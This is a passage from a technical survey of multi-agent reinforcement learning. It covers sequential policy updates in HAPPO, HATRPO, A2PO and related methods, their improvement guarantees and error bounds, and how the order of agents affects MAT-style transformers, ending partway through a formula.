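The exact procedure is impractical for large problems because it needs the advantage of every joint action in every state, and its penalty allows only tiny steps. Suppose an agent chooses evenly between two actions that have advantages of +1 and −1 in every state, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The penalty coefficient is then 39,600, and the best penalised update raises the better action's probability from 0.5 to about 0.5013. PPO's clipped objective, at the usual clip setting of 0.2, keeps increasing until that probability reaches 0.6.

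Kuba and colleagues therefore developed two approximations, HAPPO and Heterogeneous-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation (HATRPO). Both estimate all the agents' objectives from one batch of data and one estimate of the joint advantage, $\hat A(s,a)$. They account for earlier agents' updates by multiplying this estimate by those agents' importance ratios:

$$M_m(s,a) = \frac{\bar\pi_{1:m-1}(a_{1:m-1}\mid s)}{\pi_{1:m-1}(a_{1:m-1}\mid s)}\,\hat A(s,a).$$

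The first agent uses $\hat A$ unchanged. After each agent updates, the program multiplies $M_m$ by that agent's ratio and passes the result to the next agent. This gives more weight to data in which the earlier agents acted as their new policies would.

In the two-action game, suppose agent 1 lowers its probability of action 0 from 0.8 to 0.4. This is a much larger step than the clip encourages, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. Agent 1's ratio is 0.5 for action 0 and 3 for action 1.

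| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Joint advantage | Agent 1's ratio | Weighted advantage for agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | +1.4 | 0.5 | +0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | +1.4 | 3 | +4.2 |
| 1 | 1 | −1.6 | 3 | −4.8 |

Agent 1 chose action 0 in 80% of the old data. Without the ratios, agent 2's average advantage is −0.2 for action 0 and +0.8 for action 1, so agent 2 would move towards action 1. With the ratios, the averages are +0.6 and −0.4, so agent 2 correctly moves towards action 0 without collecting new data.

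HAPPO replaces the advantage in PPO's clipped objective with $M_m$ and clips only agent $m$'s own importance ratio. HATRPO instead maximises the surrogate objective while keeping the average KL divergence over states within a limit $\delta$. It uses the curvature of the KL divergence to choose a direction and a step size, then shortens the step until the objective improves enough on the sampled data.

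### Which parts of the proof still apply

HATRPO and HAPPO both replace the penalty on the largest KL divergence. HATRPO limits the average KL divergence instead, which can allow a large change in a state that the team rarely visits. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) describes using the average as a heuristic. HAPPO uses PPO's clipping, which is even looser, and *Mirror Learning* (2022) notes that PPO fails to constrain the size of its updates, whether measured by KL divergence or importance ratios.

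Kuba and colleagues found that HATRPO outperformed HAPPO on almost all of their simulated robotics tasks, and they suggest that its explicit KL limit keeps it closer to the theory. Tuning may explain part of the difference, because they set HATRPO's limit separately for each task, between 0.0001 and 0.001, but used the same clip of 0.2 for HAPPO throughout. HATRPO's limits are also far below the 0.5 in the $a_1a_2$ example. With a limit of 0.001, even a simultaneous update would improve the return in that game.

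Zhong and colleagues later proved a second guarantee that does not need the original penalty. It applies if, in every state, each agent's new policy has an expected advantage of zero or more, given its predecessors' new policies. By the decomposition, the new joint policy then has an expected joint advantage of zero or more in every state. The team's expected return therefore cannot fall, whichever states the new policy visits, so no penalty is needed to account for the change in visited states.

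This allows many kinds of limit on the update. An algorithm can subtract any penalty that is never negative and that is zero, with zero slope, at the old policy. It can also restrict the search to any neighbourhood that allows small changes in every direction. Zhong and colleagues show that HATRPO's average KL limit and HAPPO's clip both qualify. With exact advantages and exact maximisation, both algorithms therefore improve monotonically and converge to Nash equilibria.

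In practice, neither condition holds. The advantages are noisy estimates from a limited batch, and multiplying several agents' ratios adds more noise. A few gradient steps on a neural network do not find the exact maximum. Changing the network's behaviour in one state also changes it in others, so an update that helps on average may worsen behaviour in some states. The proofs also assume that agents observe the full state, but the implemented agents act on their own observations.

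Parameter sharing weakens the guarantee further because it changes several policies at once. *Improving monotonic optimization in heterogeneous multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that even sharing weights within groups of agents corrupts the importance ratios that later agents receive. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) found that in StarCraft tests with shared weights, HAPPO's results varied the most of any method tested, and some runs on one map did not converge.

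### The agents still act simultaneously

HATRPO and HAPPO use the importance ratios only during training, and their agents still act without knowing one another's current choices. After sequential training on the two-action game, agent 1 might always choose action 1 and agent 2 always choose action 0. If agent 1 then chose action 0 by mistake, agent 2 would still choose action 0 and the team would earn nothing.

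### Bertsekas's one-agent-at-a-time method

The idea of improving one agent at a time is older than HAPPO. *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2019) applied it to dynamic programming, where the aim is to minimise a cost and a model or simulator is available. Rollout starts from a simple base policy. At each state, the standard version compares every joint action by its immediate cost plus the cost of following the base policy afterwards, and takes the one with the lowest total. With $m$ agents and $s$ actions each, this requires up to $s^m$ comparisons.

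In Bertsekas's version, agent 1 chooses its best action assuming that everyone else follows the base policy. Each later agent does the same, but with the earlier agents' new actions fixed. This takes only $sm$ comparisons. In sample computations for a team of spiders chasing a fly on a grid, this version worked about as well as standard rollout.

One-at-a-time rollout can also produce coordination that the base policy lacks. In another example, two spiders on a line must catch two stationary flies. Under the base policy, each spider heads for its nearest fly, so both may chase the same one. With rollout, spider 1 compares its moves by simulating what would follow each. If spider 2 would reach the fly nearest to both first, spider 1 does better to head for the other fly.

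The proof that the cost cannot rise is short. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be two agents' base policies, $\tilde u_1$ and $\tilde u_2$ their new actions in state $x$, and $Q_\mu$ the expected cost of taking a joint action and then following the base policy. Then

$$Q_\mu(x, \tilde u_1, \tilde u_2) \le Q_\mu(x, \tilde u_1, \mu_2(x)) \le Q_\mu(x, \mu_1(x), \mu_2(x)).$$

The left-hand inequality holds because agent 2 chose its best action given $\tilde u_1$, and the right-hand one because agent 1 chose its best action given $\mu_2$. As in Zhong and colleagues' guarantee, the improvement holds in every state, so the method needs no limit on the size of a change.

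If the agents instead choose in parallel, each assuming that the others follow the base policy, this guarantee no longer holds. Bertsekas gives an example in which parallel choices raise the cost from 1 to 2, while sequential choices reduce it to 0. He suggests that agents with little effect on one another might still choose in parallel and coordinate only within closely linked groups.

Rollout takes place while the team is acting, so the agents need the current state, an agreed order for choosing actions and a way to communicate their choices. Bertsekas also describes a policy iteration method that makes the same improvements in advance, for every state, by updating the agents' policies one at a time. It produces a separate policy $\mu_i(x)$ for each agent, so agents that observe the full state can then act simultaneously.

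Bertsekas explicitly allows the update order to change between rounds, although Kuba and colleagues state that his scheme requires a fixed order. Their contribution was to extend sequential improvement to stochastic policies learned from sampled data, with a trust region to control the error.

Bertsekas proved that the policy iteration stops after a finite number of rounds if each agent keeps its current action whenever that action ties for best. The result is agent-by-agent optimal, meaning each agent's policy is a best reply to the others'. This is a Nash equilibrium, which team theorists have studied since the 1950s as "person-by-person" optimality. The method can therefore stop at a poor joint policy, as when both crate-carrying robots always go right. The starting point and the update order can affect which policy it reaches.

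For some team problems, every agent-by-agent optimal policy is also the best joint policy. Bertsekas compares updating one agent at a time to coordinate descent, which minimises a function by adjusting one variable at a time. Coordinate descent reaches the overall minimum of a smooth, strictly convex function, so Bertsekas suggests looking for such team problems among those with this structure.

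## Where the improvement guarantees weaken in practice

Practical algorithms depart from the assumptions behind the monotonic improvement theorem. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on how quickly the resulting errors grow with step size and the number of agents.

### Comparing the error bounds

Wang and colleagues derived an upper limit on the error in the estimated gain for five methods. They measure each agent's policy shift $\alpha_i$ by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in its action probabilities, in the state where the policy changes most. Moving one percentage point of probability from one action to another is a shift of 0.01. Let $A_{\max}$ be the largest absolute advantage, and let

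$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-x)}.$$

This function is zero when $x$ is zero and grows as the policies shift, because the new policies lead the team into states that the old data cover poorly. The table gives each bound and its value for four agents with equal shifts, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $A_{\max} = 1$.

| Method | Updating | Error bound | Shift of 0.01 each | Shift of 0.001 each |
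|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | Simultaneous | $4A_{\max}\sum_i \alpha_i/(1-\gamma)$ | 16 | 1.6 |
| CoPPO | Simultaneous | $4A_{\max}\sum_i \alpha_i f(\sum_j \alpha_j)$ | 12.8 | 0.45 |
| HAPPO | Sequential | Same as CoPPO | 12.8 | 0.45 |
| A2PO | Sequential | $4A_{\max}\sum_i \alpha_i f(\sum_{j\le i} \alpha_j)$ + correction error | 10.8 + correction error | 0.31 + correction error |
| New data after every agent | Sequential | $4A_{\max}\sum_i \alpha_i f(\alpha_i)$ | 7.96 | 0.14 |
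| *Largest possible estimated gain* | | $2A_{\max}\sum_i \alpha_i/(1-\gamma)$ | 8 | 0.8 |

A bound guarantees improvement only if the estimated gain exceeds the possible error. MAPPO's bound on this error is always twice the largest possible gain. Both shrink in proportion to the step size, so the bound cannot guarantee improvement, however small the step.

The other errors shrink faster than the gain. When the shift falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the largest gain falls by a factor of 10 and HAPPO's error by a factor of 28. For very small steps, the error falls with the square of the shift. HAPPO's bound can guarantee improvement once the agents' shifts add up to less than $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which is about 0.0101, or about 0.0025 each for four agents.

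Ordinary training steps are much larger. Even if every importance ratio stays within PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, an agent's policy can shift by 0.1, which is 40 times too much. The bounds are therefore useful for comparing the methods, but they do not guarantee improvement for any of them at the step sizes people use. Collecting new data after each agent's update gives the lowest error but requires four batches per round instead of one.

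### Accounting for other agents without taking turns

Agents can get HAPPO's bound without updating in turn, as in Coordinated PPO (CoPPO), which Wu, Yu and colleagues introduced in *Coordinated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2021). CoPPO multiplies each agent's advantage by the importance ratios of all the other agents, whereas HAPPO uses only those of the agents that have already updated. All the agents take each gradient step together, and CoPPO recomputes the ratios before the next one. At the first step every ratio is 1, so CoPPO's update is the same as MAPPO's. From the second step on, each agent responds to the changes the others have made so far.

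The difference matters in the two-action game, where the team does best if the agents choose different actions and both agents start by choosing action 0 with probability 0.8. Without clipping, MAPPO's agents would both keep shifting towards action 1 for as long as they trained on the same batch, and their return would end up at −1. CoPPO's agents would stop when the probability of action 0 reached 0.6, because action 0 becomes the better reply below that point. Their return would rise from 0.6 to 0.8.

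MAPPO's own bound is also much looser than it needs to be. The proof by Wang and colleagues compares the team's whole gain with one agent's estimate at a time, so it counts the gains that the other agents' estimates already include as errors. Adding up all the estimates first leaves out only the effects of agents moving together. The total error is then at most CoPPO's bound plus

$$\frac{4A_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sum_{j<i}\alpha_i\alpha_j.$$

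For the four agents in the table, this extra term is 0.24 at a shift of 0.01 and 0.0024 at a shift of 0.001. MAPPO's bound falls from 16 to 13.0 at the larger shift and from 1.6 to 0.46 at the smaller one, almost the same as HAPPO's. Simultaneous updates can therefore have a monotonic improvement guarantee too, if the penalty on each agent for changing its policy is large enough. That penalty has to grow with the size of the team. Sun, Devlin and colleagues also defend simultaneous updates in *Monotonic Improvement Guarantees under Non-stationarity for Decentralized PPO* (2022).

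The extra term in the bound is small only when the shifts are small, so the two schemes may not be equally safe with large steps.

### One agent's step can undo another's

Wang and colleagues object that HAPPO's guarantee covers only whole rounds of updates, not each agent's own update. This is because HAPPO estimates advantages once, under the old joint policy, and adjusts them only for how the already-updated agents act at the current time step, not for how they will act later in the episode.

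Suppose robot 2 chooses between two corridors. The first ends at a locked door, and the team earns 10 if robot 1 picks the right one of two keys. The second gives a guaranteed reward of 5.2. Both robots start by choosing at random, so the locked corridor is worth 5 and the expected return is 5.1. Robot 1 updates first and raises its chance of picking the right key to 0.6. The locked corridor is now worth 6 and the expected return is 5.6.

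Robot 2 should now prefer the locked corridor. But HAPPO still assigns that corridor a value of 5, because robot 1's improvement only matters one step later, at the door. The update therefore shifts robot 2's policy towards the other corridor. If robot 2's probability of taking the locked corridor drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the return falls from 5.6 to 5.52, which is still higher than the 5.1 before the round.

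In the bound that Wang and colleagues derive for a single HAPPO step, this problem appears as a term that agent $i$ cannot control:

$$\frac{4A_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sum_{j<i}\alpha_j.$$

With policy shifts of 0.01, the error term equals 12 for the fourth agent, whose own step can gain at most 2. The term is too pessimistic, since an agent that keeps its old policy cannot lower the return. A tighter analysis makes the error proportional to agent $i$'s own shift. But the gain is also proportional to that shift, so shrinking the step still does not make it safe.

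A2PO re-estimates the advantages before each agent's update. Let $\hat\pi$ be the joint policy after the earlier agents' updates, and let $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, as in PPO. The corrected advantage is

$$\hat A(s_t,a_t) = \delta_t + \sum_{k\ge 1}\gamma^k\left[\prod_{j=1}^{k}\lambda\min\left(1,\frac{\hat\pi(a_{t+j}\mid s_{t+j})}{\pi(a_{t+j}\mid s_{t+j})}\right)\right]\delta_{t+k}.$$

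This weighting reduces the influence of later events that have become less likely under the new policies. The cap at 1 stops the weights from growing when they are multiplied over many time steps, but it also makes the correction incomplete. With $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ both set to 1, the episodes where robot 1 picked the wrong key get a weight of 0.8. Those where it picked the right key would get 1.2, which the cap reduces to 1. The locked corridor's estimated value rises from 5 to 5.5, which is less than the true value of 6 but enough for robot 2 to move in the right direction.

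A2PO also clips twice. It first clips the earlier agents' combined ratio to half the usual range, then multiplies the clipped ratio by the current agent's ratio and clips the product to the full range.

The correction gives A2PO a guarantee for every agent's step, but only if the remaining error in the corrected advantages is small. With a largest advantage of 1 and a shift of 0.01, the four agents' worst errors must add up to less than about 0.019 for A2PO's bound to beat HAPPO's in the table. The condition that Wang and colleagues print leaves out a factor of $4A_{\max}\alpha_i$, which makes the allowed error 25 times too large in this case. They expect the error to shrink as the agents update their value estimates, but do not measure it.

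The experiments support the correction better than the bound does. Adding it to HAPPO improved performance significantly, and A2PO matched or outperformed a version of PPO that collected new data after each agent's update. A similar correction did not generally improve MAPPO or CoPPO.

### Multiplying importance ratios adds noise

Sequential updates also have a statistical cost. The last agent in a team of 17 multiplies its advantages by the importance ratios of 16 others. The product is correct on average, but it can vary enormously from sample to sample. In *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, Le and Ta show that its variance can grow exponentially with the number of agents. If $R$ is the product of the earlier agents' ratios, then

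$$\operatorname{Var}_{\pi}(R\,A) \le A_{\max}^2\,\mathbb{E}_{\bar\pi}[R],$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the earlier agents' new policy.

Le and Ta's example is a majority vote among 16 agents, each voting 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if at least half vote 1, and −1 otherwise, and each agent starts by voting at random. Suppose the agents update from a single sampled vote with an advantage of +1, using a penalty coefficient of 1.5. The first agent raises the probability of the action it took from 0.5 to 0.75, a ratio of 1.5. The second agent multiplies its advantage by this ratio, so it moves at least as far, and the same happens with every later agent. By the 16th agent, Le and Ta's lower limit on the expected product is $1.5^{15}/2$, or about 219.

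Most of this growth comes from learning from a single sample. With exact advantages, the first agent would raise its probability of voting 1 only to about 0.56, because an agent's vote matters only when exactly seven of the other 15 vote 1, which happens about 20% of the time. Even if every later agent made as large a change, the expected product would reach only about 1.3 by the 16th agent.

However, the problem occurs in real training. Le and Ta trained HAPPO on simulated robots and scaled the advantages so that the first agent's had a standard deviation of 1. The highest variance in later agents' advantages was about 10 in a walking robot with six agents, about 100 in a four-legged robot with eight, and a million in a humanoid with 17.

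PPO's clip discourages ratios from leaving the clip range but does not prevent it, and some must have gone far outside to produce the last of these figures. If all 16 earlier ratios had stayed at or below 1.2, their product could not have exceeded 18.5, and the variance could not have exceeded about 340. HATRPO is less vulnerable because it has an explicit KL limit.

HAPPO's random update order spreads the noise evenly among the agents over time, but does not reduce it in any one round.

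### Clipping the product

Le and Ta propose replacing the product $R$ with $\min(R, 1)$. The variance then cannot exceed $A_{\max}^2$, regardless of team size. They call the resulting algorithms clip-HAPPO and clip-HATRPO.

With the cap, however, an agent no longer fully accounts for the others' changes. The next table applies the cap to the earlier two-action game, in which agent 1's ratios are 0.5 for action 0 and 3 for action 1.

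| Weighting of the joint advantage | Agent 2's average for action 0 | Agent 2's average for action 1 | Agent 2 moves towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as in MAPPO | −0.2 | +0.8 | Action 1 |
| Full ratio, as in HAPPO | +0.6 | −0.4 | Action 0 |
| Ratio capped at 1, as in clip-HAPPO | +0.04 | +0.24 | Action 1 |

The cap reduces the ratio from 3 to 1, so agent 2 makes the same mistake as in a simultaneous update. The cap distorts the averages less when agent 1 makes smaller changes. Because of this distortion, the improvement bound in Le and Ta's paper includes an extra error term that grows with the product of two agents' shifts. This term is the same as the extra term in the tighter bound for MAPPO. A sharper calculation halves Le and Ta's term, because the cap affects only ratios above 1. In the worst case, capping the product therefore keeps only part of the advantage of updating in sequence.

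Le and Ta also prove how quickly an idealised version of their method approaches a Nash equilibrium. After $K$ rounds, no agent can gain more than

$$O\left(\frac{A_{\max}\sqrt{n\log k}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{K}}\right)$$

by changing its policy alone, where $n$ is the number of agents, $k$ is the number of actions each has and $A_{\max}$ now covers all policies. The result applies to a policy drawn at random from the $K$ rounds. Halving the possible gain takes four times as many rounds, and the constants are large. With four agents, five actions each, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $A_{\max}=1$, the proof needs about 515,000 rounds to bring the possible gain down to 1. It also assumes exact advantages. The theorem therefore shows that the bias from the cap does not prevent convergence, but it says nothing about the benefit of lower variance.

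The evidence for that benefit comes from experiments. Clip-HAPPO did best overall across nine simulated robotics tasks, and clip-HATRPO beat HATRPO on all nine. Clip-HAPPO also came first on two of three very hard StarCraft maps. On the third, with 27 marines against 30, MAPPO did slightly better and HAPPO was unstable. When Le and Ta halved the number of parallel simulations, which makes the estimates noisier, clip-HAPPO beat HAPPO on five of six robotics tasks. With a quarter of the simulations, it beat HAPPO on four. Many of these comparisons may use as few as three training runs per method.

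High variance did not always hurt learning. Le and Ta suggest that noisy updates sometimes help agents explore, and that a fixed cap of 1 may be too strict when the noise is mild.

### The status of MAT's guarantee

Agents that observe one another's actions can learn a separate response to each action, so they do not need to multiply importance ratios in this way. Wen and colleagues argue by analogy with HAPPO that MAT improves monotonically, but Amato objects that MAT does not use the earlier agents' new policies.

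That objection turns out not to matter in an idealised version of MAT. Suppose that, in every state and after every possible sequence of earlier actions, each agent's new policy does at least as well as its old one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a_i\sim\bar\pi_i(\cdot\mid s,\,a_{1:i-1})}\big[A_i(s,a_{1:i-1},a_i)\big] \ge 0.$$

Because this holds after every sequence of earlier actions, it does not matter how often the earlier agents' new policies produce each sequence. The return then cannot fall, for the same reason as in Zhong and colleagues' guarantee, and the agents can all update in parallel.

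PPO's clipped objective meets this condition if each agent maximises it exactly and separately for every sequence of earlier actions. The clipped objective equals the unclipped one at the old policy and never exceeds it elsewhere, so any policy that raises the clipped objective raises the unclipped one by at least as much.

In practice, MAT cannot meet the condition, because one network produces all the replies. A training step can improve the reply to a common action while making the reply to a rare one worse. If an earlier agent's update then makes the rare action more common, the team can do worse overall. Suppose robot 1 goes left with probability 0.2. Robot 2 follows it 50% of the time when it goes left and 80% of the time when it goes right. Going left is worth 5 to robot 1, and going right is worth 4.8. The table shows one possible update.

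| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 goes left | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Robot 2 follows robot 1 left | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Robot 2 follows robot 1 right | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Expected return | 4.84 | 4.77 |

If the other robot keeps its old policy, robot 1's change adds 0.02 to the return and robot 2's adds 0.04. Together the changes reduce the return by 0.07, because robot 1 now goes left more often and robot 2 has become worse at following it there. HAPPO's importance ratios would have given more weight to the cases where robot 1 goes left, and robot 2's change would have been evaluated as harmful.

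MAT's monotonic improvement can therefore be proved for exact updates to a policy that sets its response to each case separately, but not for the neural network that Wen and colleagues train. According to Le and Ta, *Local Optimization Achieves Global Optimality in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a stronger guarantee for a related method, which converges to the best joint policy when agents condition on earlier actions and also update in sequence.

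### Training every agent on the joint advantage

Zhao, Gao and Li raise a different objection to MAT in *Bridging MARL to SARL*, the 2026 paper that introduces the Consensus Multi-Agent Transformer (CMAT). MAT trains every agent on the joint advantage $A$, although agent $i$ contributes only the term $A_i$, so an early agent gets credit or blame for what later agents do. Later agents' policies take earlier actions into account, but the value estimate does not. Zhao, Gao and Li argue that both problems can push learning in the wrong direction.

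Before clipping, and with an exact advantage, neither problem changes the average direction. Agent $i$'s expected gradient is

$$g_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_i(a_i\mid o, a_{1:i-1})\,A(o,a)\big].$$

The advantage decomposition splits $A$ into one term $A_j$ per agent, and these terms fall into three groups:

- **Earlier agents ($j<i$).** These terms are already fixed when agent $i$ chooses. They act as a baseline, and their contribution averages to zero because the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_i$ over agent $i$'s actions is zero.
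- **Agent $i$ itself.** This term remains.
- **Later agents ($j>i$).** Each term averages to zero over agent $j$'s own actions, whatever the earlier agents have done.

The result is the same as if MAT had used the agent's own advantage:

$$g_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_i(a_i\mid o,a_{1:i-1})\,A_i(o,a_{1:i-1},a_i)\big].$$

The joint advantage makes individual updates noisier. The later agents' terms always add variance, and the earlier agents' terms usually do too, although a baseline can occasionally reduce it. The next table shows the effect in the crate game when both robots choose at random. The gradient is for the log-odds of going left.

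| Robot | Average gradient, either advantage | Variance with joint advantage | Variance with own advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 0.5 | 4.25 | 0 |
| Robot 2, after robot 1 goes left | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Robot 2, after robot 1 goes right | −1.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Robot 1's updates are the noisiest because they depend on what robot 2 happens to do next. In a larger team, every later agent's choice adds noise to the first agent's updates.

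The failure that Zhao, Gao and Li describe also comes from noise. In their example, two agents each choose A or B. The team earns 1 if both choose A and 100 if both choose B. It earns 0 if agent 1 chooses A and agent 2 chooses B, and loses 100 if agent 1 chooses B and agent 2 chooses A. Suppose agent 1 tries B early and agent 2 replies with A. The loss makes agent 1 less likely to try B again, so the team may never find the best outcome.

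When both agents choose at random, B is worth 0 to agent 1 and A is worth 0.5, so the correct average update moves agent 1 only slightly towards A. With the joint advantage, a single sample in which agent 1 chooses B pushes it about 400 times as hard as the average update, either towards B or away from it. Agent 2 has a strong incentive to reply to B with B, and once it does so slightly more than half the time, B becomes the better choice for agent 1 as well. An unlucky run of samples can still make agent 1 stop choosing B before this happens, but this would be less likely if agent 1 used its own advantage instead of the joint one.

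Clipping breaks the exact equality between the two gradients. Suppose robot 1 has raised its probability of going left to just above the clipping range. Its own advantage for going left is +1, so clipping an update based on that advantage would only remove the gradient that raises the probability further. The joint advantage is +6 when robot 2 follows and −4 when it does not. Clipping removes the gradient from the +6 samples but not from the −4 samples, which then pull robot 1 back towards its old policy.

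Repeated passes over the same batch cause a different problem. After the first gradient step, the later agents' policies have changed, but the stored data still contain their old replies. Without clipping, the joint advantage and the agent's own advantage are equally out of date and still give the same average gradient.

Whether an error in the value estimate does harm depends on how the estimate is used. If the program subtracts it from the full observed return, an inaccurate estimate is just a different baseline, so an estimate that ignores earlier actions adds variance but no bias. However, MAT normally uses generalised advantage estimation, which also relies on the estimated value of the next state. An error in that value can depend on the action the agent has just taken, and can therefore push its policy in the wrong direction.

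## How the order of agents affects acting and learning

When every agent observes the full state, the execution order does not limit what an auto-regressive joint policy can represent. The chain rule of probability works in any order:

$$\pi(a_1,a_2\mid s)=\pi(a_1\mid s)\,\pi(a_2\mid s,a_1)=\pi(a_2\mid s)\,\pi(a_1\mid s,a_2).$$

Even so, trained teams often perform better in one order than in another, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agent ordering as a key modelling choice in MAT. The equation shows only that a suitable policy exists in each order, not that a network of limited size will learn it equally easily in every order. The equation also no longer applies when agents have private information.

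### Some orders are easier to learn

The order in which agents choose can affect how hard it is to learn the correct replies. Suppose agent 1 picks a whole number from 1 to 100, agent 2 picks "prime" or "not prime", and the team earns 1 if agent 2's choice describes agent 1's number. If agent 1 chooses first, agent 2 has to learn which of the 100 numbers are prime to reply correctly to all of them. If agent 2 chooses first, agent 1 needs to know only one prime and one non-prime. A large enough table could store the replies for either order, but a small network with limited training will learn them much sooner when agent 2 chooses first.

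The order also affects what early agents learn while later agents are still replying badly. In the game from *Bridging MARL to SARL*, the team earns 1 if both agents choose A and 100 if both choose B. It earns 0 if agent 1 chooses A and agent 2 chooses B, and −100 if agent 1 chooses B and agent 2 chooses A. The table shows what happens if the first agent chooses the action with the higher average reward against random replies and the second agent then gives its best reply.

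| Agent choosing first | Average reward for A | Average reward for B | First agent's choice | Second agent's reply | Team's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.5 | 0 | A | A | 1 |
| Agent 2 | −49.5 | 50 | B | B | 100 |

Letting agent 1 go first is no longer a disadvantage if agent 1 keeps trying B until agent 2 learns to respond with B.

Zhao, Gao and Li attribute MAT's sensitivity to order mainly to its use of the joint advantage for every agent. In the crate game, the resulting noise was much greater for the robot that chose first, so the order can determine which agent has the hardest time learning.

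### When only one agent has the relevant information

As in the locked-door example, private information can make one order better than another no matter how long the agents train. Suppose two agents reach a fork in the road and earn a reward of 1 only if both take the correct branch. The correct branch is equally likely to be left or right, and only agent 1 can read the signpost. The agents share their actions but not their observations.

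If agent 1 chooses first, agent 2 can copy it and the team always succeeds. If agent 2 chooses first, it can only guess, so the team succeeds at most half the time.

Sometimes no fixed order achieves the best possible success rate. If a randomly chosen agent can read the signpost in each episode, any fixed order succeeds 75% of the time, because the agents always succeed when the informed agent goes first and succeed half the time when it goes second. Choosing the order at random also gives 75%. Letting the informed agent go first would give 100%, but the method that sets the order would need information about which agent that is.

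In other tasks, changing the order does not help. Suppose each agent sees the result of its own coin toss and has to name its partner's, and the team succeeds only if both are right. Whichever agent goes first can only guess, so neither order succeeds more than half the time. Agents that act independently do just as well if each names its own result, because both are right whenever the coins match.

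If the agents share all their observations, as they do in MAT, either order can solve both tasks. PMAT and AOAD-MAT, the two best-known methods for learning an execution order, extend MAT, so their agents also share all observations. Any benefit from the learned order should therefore come from making good replies easier to learn.

### Fixed and random execution orders

The simplest choice is to keep one arbitrary order throughout, as MAT does. *AOAD-MAT* tests several alternatives on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose six joints are each controlled by a separate agent. Choosing actions from the rear foot to the front foot worked better than the reverse. Fixed orders also did slightly better than random ones, whether the random order changed every episode or every time step.

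Random orders give the network more to learn, because any subset of an agent's teammates may have chosen before it, whereas in a fixed order its predecessors are always the same. With ten agents, each agent has 512 possible sets of predecessors instead of one.

In *PMAT*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also trained MAT with random orders and found that its results varied widely between runs on some tasks, particularly a football counterattack. By contrast, random orders made Fu and colleagues' results on the Bridge game more consistent, although their aim was a policy that could play several solutions.

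### PMAT: sampling an order from learned scores

Hu and colleagues' Prioritized Multi-Agent Transformer (PMAT) chooses a new order of agents at every time step. They define the best order as the one leading to the joint action with the highest joint advantage. Finding it by trial would mean comparing $n!$ orders for $n$ agents, which is 24 for four agents and 3,628,800 for ten.

PMAT instead uses a small network to give each agent a score $z_i$, based on the encoder's representation of its observation. During training, it draws the order $\sigma$ from a Plackett–Luce distribution, a standard model of rankings:

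$$P(\sigma\mid z)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\exp z_{\sigma(i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{n}\exp z_{\sigma(j)}}.$$

Here $\sigma(i)$ is the agent in position $i$. The program picks the first agent with probability proportional to $\exp z$, then uses the same rule to pick each next agent from those that remain. If agents 1, 2 and 3 have weights $\exp z$ of 3, 2 and 1, the order 1, 2, 3 has probability $\frac{3}{6}\times\frac{2}{3}=\frac13$, and the reverse order has probability $\frac16\times\frac25=\frac1{15}$.

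Sorting the agents by score would be simpler, but a small change in a score usually leaves the order unchanged, so the network would get no gradient. When two scores are almost equal, a tiny change can also swap the agents. If the order is sampled instead, a small change in the scores causes a small change in the probability of each order. PMAT still uses a deterministic order at execution, so such swaps remain possible there.

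The scoring network trains on PPO's clipped objective, using the importance ratio of the whole order:

$$\rho^\sigma_t=\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\sigma\mid z_t)}{P_{\text{old}}(\sigma\mid z_t)}.$$

This ratio multiplies the same joint advantage that trains the actions. The signal for learning the order is noisy because a good outcome may result more from a lucky action than from the order. Even when every order is equally good, training raises the probability of the order in which a lucky action occurred.

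The next table compares PMAT with ordinary MAT, using three training runs for each.

| Task | Measure | MAT | PMAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft: 10 Marines against 11 | Win rate | 97.5% | 99.4% |
| StarCraft: MMM2, a mixed team of ten | Win rate | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Football: pass and shoot | Average score | 0.947 | 0.964 |
| Football: counterattack | Average score | 0.780 | 0.899 |

PMAT also outperformed MAT on two versions of a simulated four-legged robot, and it outperformed randomly ordered MAT on every task where Hu and colleagues compared the two. In StarCraft, the gain was larger for the mixed team than for the team of identical units. Hu and colleagues suggest that agents with different roles depend more on the order of decisions.

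PMAT's lead on MMM2 may partly reflect faster learning, since Hu and colleagues trained for only 5 million steps. In Takayama and Fujita's experiments, ordinary MAT reached a 100% win rate on that map. PMAT also has an extra setting to tune, the weight of the ordering objective, which Hu and colleagues set separately for each task, from 0.0001 to 0.1.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with a footballer who has a clear shot but not the ball. He decides to shoot, and his teammate then decides to pass to him. He cannot score before the ball arrives, so at this time step his decision is mainly a signal to his teammate of what he intends to do.

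### AOAD-MAT: predicting who should choose next

PMAT sets the whole order before any agent chooses an action. AOAD-MAT, short for Agent Order of Action Decisions-MAT, builds the order one agent at a time. At each decoding step, the network outputs two distributions, one over the current agent's actions and one over which agent should choose next. Both depend on the actions of earlier agents, so the order can change with those actions. The designer still has to pick the first agent.

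Predicting the next agent is an auxiliary task, trained together with the choice of actions. If $\rho_a$ is the importance ratio for the action and $\rho_i$ the ratio for the next agent, the decoder maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_a\rho_i\hat A,\ \text{clip}(\rho_a\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\hat A\big),$$

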